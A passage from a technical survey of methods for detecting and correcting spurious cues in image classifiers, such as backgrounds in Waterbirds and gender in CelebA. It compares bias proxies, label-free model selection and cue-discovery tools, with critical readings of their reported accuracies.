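The effect of this on the cue is visible in the first training step, where the gradient on a logit is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the correct label. Among the 500 pictures that the proxy classifies as landbirds, the 475 landbirds contribute a total of 475 × 0.05 = 23.75 towards "landbird", and the 25 waterbirds contribute 25 × 0.95 = 23.75 in the opposite direction. These contributions cancel, so the network gains nothing from learning to associate land with "landbird". Under ordinary training, the correct label starts with a probability of 0.5 for every picture, so the totals are 237.5 and 12.5, and the network learns the background at once.

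### What uLA achieved

Tsirigotis and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with published results for other methods.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, first source | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| ERM, second source | Validation | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| MaskTune | None | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | None | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Logit correction | Validation | 90.5% | 88.1% |
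| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

uLA developed from logit correction, which trains its proxy alongside the main network. When uLA appeared in 2023, it had the best CelebA result of any method in this comparison that used no group labels.

The second ERM result is a fairer standard for uLA than the first, over which its gain looks very large. Tsirigotis and colleagues list the first result, 72.6% and 47.2%, as needing no group labels, but it comes from *Just Train Twice*, which chose ERM's settings by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation images. Another paper chose them the same way and got 86.7% and 77.8%, so ERM's score depends heavily on how the settings are searched. On Waterbirds, uLA therefore did no better than a well-tuned ERM network, although uLA's settings were chosen without group labels. On CelebA, uLA was almost 9 points better, which is about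 two standard errors given the 180 blond men in the test set and the spread of 3.7 points between runs.

The Waterbirds result is also little evidence about self-supervised features, because for that dataset Tsirigotis and colleagues skipped the first step and used a ready-made ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They fitted its probe for only 50 steps of 64 images, less than one pass through the training set. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the best settings found were the shortest probe training, the lowest τ and the highest η in the range they tried. With η = 3, the value for Waterbirds, the logit difference in the example above would be 8.8 instead of 2.9. These extreme settings suggest that the real proxies needed considerable correction, and that a wider search might have found better ones. Stopping time still mattered with a frozen backbone, though Tsirigotis and colleagues report that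 it mattered less on photographs with added image damage.

The results on those damaged photographs are better evidence for the self-supervised version. With 1% of the training images in minority groups, ERM had a group-balanced accuracy of 25.8% and Group DRO had 38.3%. uLA reached 62.5%, 59.7% or 50.1%, depending on which of three self-supervised methods trained the backbone. Pretraining alone does not explain the gain, because ordinary fine-tuning from the same backbone was not much better than training from scratch.

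A bias proxy can work only if the backbone encodes the spurious cue. Self-supervised training often alters the colours of images, which could teach a backbone to ignore colour. Tsirigotis and colleagues checked for this by training linear classifiers to predict the cues from the backbone's features. On balanced data, these classifiers identified a digit's colour with 96% accuracy and the recorded gender in CelebA with 91%.

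### Shapes and colours that never met in training

Reweighting cannot help a group with no training images. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of a robotic arm holding an object with one of six shapes and one of six colours. The classifier had to name the shape. In training, each shape appeared in only some of the colours, while the test set covered all 36 shape-colour pairs equally.

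| Colours per shape in training | Pairs seen in training | ERM | Group DRO | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

ERM's accuracy is close to the share of pairs it had seen, as would happen if it got nearly all familiar pairs right and nearly all new ones wrong. With three colours per shape, uLA got about 61% of the new pairs right, assuming it got all the familiar ones right.

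Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's improvement on this task to self-supervised pretraining. In an ablation, a version of the method that used the true colours did much better than uLA, so the proxy had failed to recover the colour and does not explain the improvement. On CelebA and the damaged photographs, however, the proxy worked almost as well as true cue labels.

The failure probably occurred because no picture in this training set goes against a usual pairing. Each shape appears equally often in each of its three colours. A linear classifier on the self-supervised features identified the shape correctly in 98% of pictures with familiar shape-colour pairs. A proxy that makes so few mistakes mostly matches the labels and gives no information about colour.

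### Choosing a model without group labels

Every method described so far has settings to choose, including when to stop training, and the choice can affect results more than the method does. *Just Train Twice* reports worst-group test accuracy twice, once with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation images and once with settings chosen by average accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | Waterbirds, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average |
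|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

A method can thus avoid group labels in training and still depend on them for nearly all its benefit, though it may not need many. *Just Train Twice* still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth.

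uLA uses its proxy a second time to avoid this dependence. It sorts the validation images by label y and proxy prediction b, measures a candidate model's accuracy in each cell, and averages over the cells:

$$\widehat{A}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,\,b} \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on images with label } y \text{ and prediction } b,$$

where K is the number of labels. If the proxy followed the background exactly, the four cells for waterbirds and landbirds would be the four true groups, and a candidate that used only the background would score 50%. For tasks with few labels, including Waterbirds and CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues used the lowest cell instead of the average. With ten labels there are 100 cells, and the lowest could rest on very few images.

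The criterion was tested on the damaged photographs, using networks trained with many different settings. Its correlation with true group-balanced accuracy was 0.82 when the proxy was a linear probe on a self-supervised backbone and 0.69 when the proxy was a network trained end to end with labels, a difference of about two standard errors. An end-to-end network can fit its whole training set. Its predictions then hardly differ from the labels, so the criterion becomes ordinary accuracy.

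Worst-class accuracy is a simpler alternative that needs no proxy. Yang and colleagues compared several criteria for deciding when to stop training, measuring how far each fell short of the best possible choice in percentage points of worst-group test accuracy. The average covers six datasets.

| Stopping criterion | Average shortfall | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
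| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

This is a strong result for such a simple criterion, but it depends on the data. In CelebA, the worst group belongs to the rare class, so a model that does badly on blond people in general also does badly on blond men. In the collection of 1,000 birds, the classes are equally common, and worst-class accuracy ranked the background classifier above the shape classifier. uLA's criterion with a good proxy would reverse that order.

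Results on Waterbirds cannot show which criterion is better, because the validation set has balanced backgrounds, so even per-class accuracy penalizes a model that uses the background. uLA's Waterbirds result also benefits from this balancing, so it is not entirely free of group information.

The older proxies did poorly in Yang and colleagues' comparison when no group labels were available and settings were chosen by worst-class accuracy. Averaged over 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 52.9% for Learning from Failure and 59.9% for ERM. Some of those datasets have problems other than a spurious correlation, but even on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice was only slightly better than ERM (71.2% against 69.1%), and on CelebA it was worse (48.3% against 57.6%).

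Deep Feature Reweighting is a better option for a developer who knows the cue and can label a few hundred images. It scored higher on Waterbirds than any proxy method here.

### Making the proxy more biased

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, made a bias proxy from frozen CLIP features by removing the label information from them. They needed only the class names, not a description of the cue. The method is named after its three steps.

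**Project.** CLIP's text encoder turns "a photo of a waterbird." and "a photo of a landbird." into two vectors, which form the rows of a matrix Z. The projection

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} Z$$

removes from an image's feature vector everything that lies in the directions of those text vectors. A linear classifier trained on what remains is the proxy. Its loss corrects for class sizes, so that its mistakes reflect the cue and not a preference for the commoner label.

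The method assigns each training image to a pseudo-group based on its label and whether the proxy classified it correctly. A second linear classifier, the probe, learns to predict the pseudo-group from the full features. As in uLA, its training includes a log term, which here is τ times the logarithm of each pseudo-group's share of the data.

The aggregation step adds the weight vectors of all pseudo-groups with the same label. The resulting vectors, one per label, form the final classifier. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the whole procedure trains only 4,096 parameters for this classifier.

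A small regression shows why projection makes the proxy more biased. Let the core feature equal the label, and let the cue agree with the label in 95% of images, with all three coded as +1 or −1. Least squares on both features gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0. Without the core feature, the best weight for the cue is its correlation with the label, 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. More generally, Zhu and colleagues prove that the cue's weight changes from γ to

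$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s \cdot r_o}{r_s \cdot r_s},$$

where r_s is the cue and r_o is the deleted features' contribution to the label, each after subtracting whatever the remaining features can predict. The weight rises if those two quantities are positively correlated, as they should be when most waterbirds are on water.

On Waterbirds, the proxy's mistakes included 45 of the waterbirds on land (80.4%), against 44 (78.6%) for *Just Train Twice* with the same backbone. Precision improved more. Waterbirds on land made up 44.3% of the images the proxy selected, against 24.1% for *Just Train Twice*, so the proxy selected about 80 fewer images from other groups.

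The table gives worst-group accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Linear classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Without projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Without the log term | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| With true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Projection helped most on CelebA, where it added 21 points and made the method perform almost as well as using true group labels. Automatic Feature Reweighting had failed there because its first classifier misclassified many blond women as well as blond men. Once projection removes the "blond" direction, the proxy presumably relies more on gender, so its mistakes distinguish the two groups better. On Waterbirds and MetaShift, projection added less than 3 points.

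Zhu and colleagues still chose their models by worst-group validation accuracy, except on BAR, a collection of photographs of six actions that each usually happen in one kind of place. BAR has no validation set, so they used the final model, which scored 76.8%, compared with 54.9% for ERM. But zero-shot CLIP already scored 74.4%, so the proxy may have contributed little there.

In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to proxies that come from a separate model, because the groups then reflect that model's features rather than those of the network being trained. Their method computes an average feature vector, or prototype, for each class during training. It then measures how much closer each image is to its own class's prototype than to the nearest other one. Images below the median on this measure form one set and the rest form another. Further training penalizes rules that do not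 work equally well in both sets.

Such a split is necessarily rough. Even if all 240 minority images of Waterbirds fell into the lower half, they would be only 10% of it. But the sets do not have to match the groups, as long as the cue predicts the label more reliably in one set than in the other. Wang and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels, though they took most of the competing results from other papers, which used differing protocols. *ProME* also uses group-labelled validation images to fit its last layer and select its final model, so it replaces only the group labels in the training set.

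### When a proxy fails

A better backbone can produce a worse bias proxy. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary linear probe on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 7.9% with CLIP's ResNet-50 but 65.9% with its larger ViT-L/14. The larger model's probe evidently relies much more on the bird, so many minority images would not be among its mistakes.

The log term then reduces the influence of images that the proxy classifies correctly. Suppose a proxy correctly recognizes 12 of the 25 waterbirds on land and 12 of the 25 landbirds on water, as well as all the majority images. An image that the proxy labels "waterbird" then has a 487/500, or 0.97, probability of being one. The 12 waterbirds on land start from this adjusted probability and barely influence training, even though images like these could teach the network to ignore the background. Projection is one way to stop a proxy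 from using the core feature, but it can remove only what the class names capture, and it needs a backbone with a matching text encoder.

At the opposite extreme, when a cue predicts the label perfectly, the training set has no exceptions for the proxy to misclassify. *BiasEdit* (2026) tested existing correction methods on training sets with no minority images. The resulting models did very well on test images with the usual pairing of cue and label, but their accuracy on the other test images was often below chance. *BiasEdit* therefore detects likely cues and edits training images to create the missing combinations. It also recommends choosing models on a validation set where the correlation is weaker than in the training data, and edited images can supply such a set.

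A proxy can fail to distinguish minority images from hard or mislabelled ones. If 2% of the labels in the Waterbirds training set were flipped at random, about 70 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", alongside 55 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. A proxy that uses the background would predict "landbird" for all 125, so more than half of the images selected as waterbirds on land would be mislabelled. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* points out that the problem is worse when the wrong labels are concentrated in minority groups.

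That paper replaces the proxy with a small validation set that has clean labels and known groups. It builds a reference collection in which minority groups have most of the weight, then calculates how far weight would have to move in feature space to turn the training set into the reference. Training images that would reduce this distance get more weight. The paper compares only images with the same label, so a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" should have features unlike those of the reference waterbirds and receive little weight. The method again requires someone to know the cue and label it.

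Correcting for several spurious cues at once is even harder. A proxy for a two-label task has only two possible outputs, so it cannot record both the scene and the second object in an UrbanCars picture. If the proxy follows the scene, the main network can still rely on the object after correcting for the proxy's mistakes, as happened with Group DRO when it had only the scene labels.

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by comparing images directly. The method finds pairs of training images with different labels but very similar frozen features. If CLIP gives a city car and a country car nearly the same features, the images probably share a scene, an object or both. In UrbanCars, 18.1% of all pairs with different labels share a cue. Among the 986 most similar pairs that the method selected out of 16 million, 94.8%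 share a cue and 47.6% share both.

The method then learns a linear map of the features that pushes these pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar pictures with the same label. A linear classifier on the new features was 81.2% accurate in the worst group with two unusual cues, compared with 38.7% on the original features. The scores are consistent with a group of only 62 test images, which would give a standard error of about 5 points, but the gain is far larger. Removing either part of the objective lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

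Methods that first described the cues in words did worse than no correction. One, PRISM, prompts a language model for likely cues based on the class names, then removes those cues from CLIP's features. It scored 3.2% in the same group with these cues and 17.7% when Mertia and colleagues supplied the true ones. They suggest that the text directions for scene and object overlap (cosine similarity 0.58), so that removing one leaves part of the other behind.

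On Waterbirds, which has a single cue, the gain from the new map was smaller, from 73.7% to 80.0%. The approach also assumes that pictures with different labels look alike mainly because they share a cue. Two species that really resemble each other would also produce close pairs, and only someone who looks at the pictures can tell the two cases apart.

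## Finding unknown cues with frozen features

A developer can use a bias proxy to correct for an unidentified cue and may still not know what the cue was. To collect better photographs or warn users, the developer has to know whether it was water, a bird feeder or a watermark. Frozen features make it practical to search for the cue, because a developer can cluster them, compare them with words, or use them to check a suspected cue on thousands of images. A common mistake is to treat evidence that the features contain a cue as evidence that the classifier uses it.

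### Readable, correlated and relied on

A cue is readable if a probe on frozen features can predict it in new images clearly better than guessing. Testing this requires some images labelled for the cue. A cue is correlated with a label if images with the cue have that label more or less often than images in general. Testing this requires only counting training images, without using a network. A classifier relies on a cue if its predictions change when the cue changes and the rest of the image stays the same. Testing this requires edited or pasted images, or at least photographs that differ in little besides the cue.

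Suppose a developer fits two last layers to the same frozen backbone and the same biased bird photographs. One uses ERM, and the other gives the four groups equal weight. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Last layer | Background readable from features | Background matches label in training | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 95% | 97% | 45% |
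| Groups weighted equally | 97% | 95% | 91% | 90% |

The first two figures are the same in both rows because they describe the features and photographs, which both classifiers share. Only the accuracies show that one classifier relies on the background and the other hardly does.

Networks trained to detect disease in medical images can also encode patients' age, sex and race, even though nobody trained them to. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* showed this by freezing the features of disease classifiers and fitting new last layers that could predict these attributes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether such networks also rely on age. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and used a second output to make the features encode age more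 or less strongly. Then they measured how much the error rates changed with the patient's age.

Knowing how well these networks encoded age was almost no help in predicting how much their performance varied with age. Two sets of them encoded age about equally well, with an average prediction error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. In one set, the training patients with and without fluid were of similar age, and performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life. In the other, the patients with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than those without, and performance differed by 47% per decade.

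Age could be read from the features of a classifier of skin conditions, and it was correlated with acne. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others. The classifier missed acne more often in older patients, but this disparity did not change significantly when the classifier encoded age more or less strongly (rank correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut did not cause the disparity. This is weaker evidence than the X-ray comparison, because they treat a correlation of −0.22 in their original X-ray data as evidence of a shortcut, and the two values differ by much less than their uncertainty.

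Researchers who study language models ran into the same problem. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) describes a property's extractability from the features as necessary but not sufficient for the model to use it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests use by removing a property from the features and measuring the effect on the main task. The control, described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. With images, this test can mislead when bird and background are entangled, because removing the background can then lower accuracy even in a classifier that ignored it.

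### Clustering the images of one class

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced an early method, GEORGE, that looks for hidden groups without any guess about the cue:

1. Train a network by ERM on the ordinary labels and compute the features of every training image.
2. Compress the features to fewer dimensions and cluster the images of each class separately. A measure of how well the clusters separate sets their number, and a second pass splits them further to find small ones.
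3. Treat the clusters as groups, both for measuring accuracy and for training a new network with Group DRO.

The method has a sound basis because a classifier's predictions depend only on its features. If it gets waterbirds on land wrong more often than waterbirds on water, the two groups must differ in those features. The larger the difference in accuracy, the easier the groups should be to separate.

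Sohoni and colleagues compared the clusters with known groups. In every run, at least one cluster matched or exceeded the figures below.

| Hidden group | Share of its class | Share of the cluster | Portion of the group captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| Blond men, pretrained features | 6% | 93% | 68% |

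At these rates, the first cluster would contain 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and more than 200 waterbirds on water. Mixing groups in this way makes a failure look less severe than it is. For ERM on CelebA, the lowest accuracy in any cluster was 56.7%, while the true worst-group accuracy was 40.3%. The lowest cluster accuracy was still a much better sign of the failure than the overall accuracy of 95.7%.

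For the last row, Sohoni and colleagues clustered the features of a separate pretrained network, BiT, instead of those of the ERM classifier. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA after Group DRO from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with true group labels. But the ERM features worked better on their other datasets, and a developer without group labels could not have known for sure which features to cluster.

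GEORGE also found a group outside the original labelling scheme. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images contain a coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, the clustering also divided the benign images without a patch, and at least 77% of the images in one of the resulting clusters came from lesions that had needed a biopsy. In every other cluster the share was below 7%. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy group. Clustering does not identify what the images in a group share, so somebody had to work that out, and in this case the collection included biopsy records.

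### Splitting each class by its mistakes

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* divides images by whether the network classifies them correctly, much as a bias proxy does, and makes the division part of the final classifier:

1. Train a network for one to three passes through the data.
2. Within each class, put the images it gets right in an "easy" group and the others in a "hard" group.
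3. Give every group its own output and train again, first the new layers alone and then the whole network.
4. Repeat the split if accuracy in the worst of the discovered groups holds up.

On test images, the hard groups contained 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, compared with 76.2% and 53.7% for GEORGE with its own ERM features.

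Like any bias proxy, the first network has to follow the cue closely. Let ρ be the share of training images with the usual pairing, and ε the share in which the network's prediction departs from the cue. The minority share of the hard images is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With ρ = 0.95, this is 72% for ε = 0.02 but only 32% for ε = 0.1.

Keeping the backbone frozen throughout lowered worst-group accuracy to 42.3% on Waterbirds and 45.2% on CelebA. The paper attributes this to pretrained features being unable to resolve the hard images. That seems doubtful for Waterbirds, because Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.7% from an ImageNet ResNet-50 without fine-tuning it. They had balanced group labels, so this paper's imperfect groups are a likelier cause of the failure than missing information about the birds in the features.

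The method assigns images to groups without human labels, but it does not name the groups. To identify the cue behind each group, the researchers inspected heatmaps for five randomly chosen images from each. The heatmaps highlighted the lake in the easy waterbird group and the bird's body in the hard one.

### Comparing a probe's weights with words

CLIP places images and text in the same space, so the weights of a linear probe on its image features can be compared directly with the vectors of words. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, used this to attach names to cues. Their method, BEE, works as follows:

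1. Run a captioning model on the training images and extract key phrases from the captions.
2. Remove phrases related to any class, using a language model and a dictionary of word relations. "Gull" would go and "lake" would stay.
3. Start a linear probe from the text vectors of the class names and train it on the image features.
4. Score each remaining phrase c for each class k by

$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot t_c - \min_{j}\, w_j \cdot t_c,$$

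where w_k is the trained weight vector for class k and t_c is the text vector of the phrase.

5. Sort the scores and keep the phrases above the point where the curve bends most.

If "forest" has a similarity of 0.30 with the landbird weights and 0.12 with the waterbird weights, its score is 0.18 for landbirds and 0 for waterbirds. A phrase that is equally similar to both sets of weights gets a score of 0 for each class. On Waterbirds, the method returned forest, bamboo and grass for landbirds, and water, lake and boat for waterbirds.

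These answers were expected. ImageNet was a more interesting test because nobody had a complete list of its cues. Păduraru and colleagues chose three of the suggested cues and generated 1,000 pictures for each prompt, with and without the cue. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the prompts, then classified them with a CLIP model trained on ImageNet.

| Animal in the picture | Added cue | Animal recognized, without cue | Animal recognized, with cue | Wrong class the cue should trigger |
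|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The first result is strong evidence of reliance, since nearly all the misclassified pictures were assigned to the class the method had predicted. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained separately on ImageNet also fell from 100% to 30.1% on the peafowl pictures, which suggests that the cue comes from the dataset and not just from CLIP. In a smaller check with a different image generator, the probe misclassified 10 of 20 pictures of a peafowl with a firefighter, always as a fire truck.

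The shrimp result is harder to interpret. More than half of those pictures received a label other than the dog or the lobster, perhaps because the added food made the scene confusing. Shrimp also look rather like lobsters, so the result may reflect ordinary visual confusion. Adding an unrelated object of similar size would have helped separate these explanations.

The score does not prove that training created the link, because it uses the final weights, which were initialized from the class name's embedding. "Firemen" is probably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's text space even before the classifier is trained. Comparing each score with its value before training would show how much training on the images added. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that formally separating the dataset's influence from the pretrained model's is an open problem.

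BEE can work when the data contain no exceptions to the usual pairing, where methods that rely on a model's mistakes have few to use. In a version of Waterbirds without minority images, Păduraru and colleagues made the probe's class weights equally similar to each suspected cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they used random unrelated phrases instead. On CelebA it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%, so putting a cue into words was not always enough to correct for it.

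### Ranking images by a suspected cue

*SpurLens* starts with candidate names and measures whether each makes a difference to accuracy. It tests general image-text models, but the same comparison works for a classifier:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 objects or backgrounds that often appear with the target object, and filter out parts of the object and things that are hard to detect.
2. Run an object detector on photographs of the target, and sort them by its confidence that the candidate is present.
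3. Ask the model under test whether it sees the target in the top K and bottom K photographs, using three wordings of the question.
4. Subtract the accuracy at the bottom from the accuracy at the top, and report the candidate with the largest gap.

K was 50 or 100. The test data were COCO (everyday scenes), 100 ImageNet classes, and HardImageNet (15 classes with strong misleading cues). The table gives averages over classes. Its last column shows the largest gap among 16 random rankings, averaged over repeated draws.

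| Model and data | Cue present | Cue absent | Gap in points | Largest random gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, HardImageNet | 99.3% | 93.4% | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, COCO | 95.3% | 80.1% | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2, 100 ImageNet classes | 90.6% | 72.9% | 17.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, COCO | 88.0% | 67.6% | 20.4 | 10.6 |

The random rankings are needed to interpret these results. With 50 photographs at each end and an accuracy of 90%, a single gap has a standard error of 6 points, and picking the largest of several gaps makes chance differences look like cues. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset that have a random baseline, the random gap was more than half the size of the reported gap. On HardImageNet, Qwen2-VL's gap was barely larger than the random one. The baseline may even be too low, because the reported gap was the largest among up to 32 candidates, while the random gap was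 the largest among only 16 rankings. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring its gap on the other half would remove most of the bias from picking the largest gap.

The detector was fairly reliable. People agreed with it about whether the cue was present in 93% of the COCO photographs they checked and 89% of the ImageNet ones. For 20 pairs of object and cue, the gaps calculated from human labels had a correlation of 0.99 with those calculated from the detector's labels. This supports the ranking but does not show that the cue caused the gap. For example, Llama-3.2 recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as warehouses, but a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller or partly hidden. An appendix mentions manual review of the detector's results, so the procedure involved more human judgement than its description as free of human supervision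 suggests.

The researchers also applied the comparison to frozen features, fitting a linear probe for each HardImageNet class to Qwen2-VL's image features and using an existing ranking of the photographs. The average gap was about 8 points, so the image features alone were enough to produce a gap. But across the 15 classes, the probes' gaps correlated with the full model's at only 0.25, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. This gives little support to the paper's view that the image encoder is largely responsible for the full model's errors.

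Candidate cues can also come from the images themselves. *SPELUNKA* (2026) extracts objects, descriptions and settings from captions, then tests a model's associations with them. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses relations between concepts inside a vision transformer to find cues without human annotation, and reports some for ImageNet's freight car and hummingbird classes.

### Cues that a detector cannot see or name

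Clustering and probes can find only cues that the backbone encodes. This is harmless when the features come from the classifier under test, because its last layer has the same limit, but it is a serious problem when they come from a different network. Păduraru and colleagues warn that CLIP's features can lose pixel-level cues, in which case BEE cannot find them even if another classifier relies on them. Finding no misleading cues with a single backbone is therefore weak evidence that a dataset has none.

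Other cues are readable but have no convenient name. A captioning model is unlikely to mention the trace that a particular camera leaves in an image, and GPT-4 is unlikely to suggest it. Lighting could easily differ between two classes, but *SpurLens* excludes "sunlight" because an object detector cannot draw a box around it.

Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, avoid part of this problem by finding visual patterns first and naming them later. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Each entry tends to respond to one recurring pattern, and a language model describes the images that activate it most. The descriptions are for human readers and do not affect the analysis, so a poorly described pattern can still count. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also looks for suspicious directions in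 a frozen model without using labels for the cue.

*ConceptScope* shows that a cue is correlated with a class, but not that a classifier relies on it. In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback turtle photographs show a beach and 15% an underwater scene. This imbalance is a good reason to test a turtle classifier on underwater photographs, but the classifier might recognize the shell against any background. The method flags a background pattern when its average strength in a class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for such patterns. Because this threshold is relative, some pattern will nearly always pass it, even in a class whose backgrounds are varied enough to do no harm.

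### Testing detectors on cues that are already known

Most evaluations test whether a detector can rediscover a cue that researchers have already recorded. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that benchmarks for finding groups of errors mainly use simplified correlations such as those in Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++. These datasets are convenient because each image has a group label, but they make the search easier than in practice. For example, researchers know that Waterbirds has one dominant cue with a simple name, and can choose the number of groups or the wording of prompts to suit it.

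Scoring detectors by their agreement with the known groups has a similar problem. If a detector finds a real cue that nobody recorded, such as the pose of the bird, the find counts as a false alarm, and missing the cue carries no penalty. High agreement is therefore a poor measure of how many unknown cues a detector would find in a new collection.

A validation set balanced across groups can also help reveal the unknown cue. *CB-SLICE* (2026) therefore draws its validation images from the Waterbirds training set instead of using the official balanced set. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* kept the balanced set. It chose its settings without group labels, but the extra minority images probably made its discovered groups a better guide for that choice than they would be in an ordinary random split.

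Planting a cue gives a fairer test, provided that the classifier has learned it. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) trained a classifier for collapsed lungs on X-rays in which medical devices were linked to the absence of the disease. Before testing the detector, it required the classifier's accuracy to differ by at least 10% between images with and without the planted attribute. Without that check, a detector could fail because the classifier did not rely on the cue. The people running the detector should also not know which cue was planted, or they can steer the search towards it.

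## Spurious cues that pretrained backbones bring with them

A developer who freezes a backbone can balance the images that train the last layer, but not the images that trained the backbone. Internet photographs of gulls usually show water too, so a pretraining collection can teach the same spurious correlation as a biased training set. The newest backbones are trained on billions of images, which might include enough gulls on land for the backbones to distinguish the bird from the water.

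### Current scores on Waterbirds

Zero-shot classification can show whether a backbone brings spurious cues with it, because the classifier never trains on the benchmark's biased images. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer image-text backbone from Google. Both had an average accuracy of over 72% but a worst-group accuracy of about 51%.

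The table compares their results with those in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) and *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026). The backbones are vision transformers (ViTs), whose standard sizes include small (S), base (B), large (L), huge (H) and giant (G). DINOv2 has no text encoder, so it cannot classify zero-shot.

| Frozen backbone | Source | Zero-shot | Linear probe, 95% correlation | Linear probe, 100% correlation |
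|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B | Zaazou and Thomas | 50.9% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B | Zaazou and Thomas | 51.3% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L | Setlur and colleagues | 59.4% | 70.7% | – |
| DINOv2, ViT-S | Rammohan and colleagues | – | 72.7% | – |
| DINOv2, ViT-G | Rammohan and colleagues | – | 92.8% | – |

At 100% correlation, the probes did much worse than guessing in the worst group, so they mostly relied on the background when it contradicted the bird. Comparisons between sources are rough. Rammohan and colleagues also tested an image-text ViT-L zero-shot and got 46.9%, about 12 points below the figure in the table, probably because the pretraining images and prompts differed.

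Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found a similar spread in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. Ordinary last layers on four frozen backbones had worst-group accuracies from 20% to 84% across Waterbirds and CelebA. The bias also distorted the classifiers' uncertainty estimates. Each classifier returned a set of labels that was meant to include the right one 90% of the time. In one case, the sets included the right label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate threshold for each group closed most of this gap without retraining, though this requires knowing or predicting each image's background.

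### Do larger models do better?

Early results favoured large-scale pretraining. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) reported 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a fine-tuned ViT-B. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* found that models with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy too, although on Waterbirds many models had worst-group accuracy near 20% regardless of their average.

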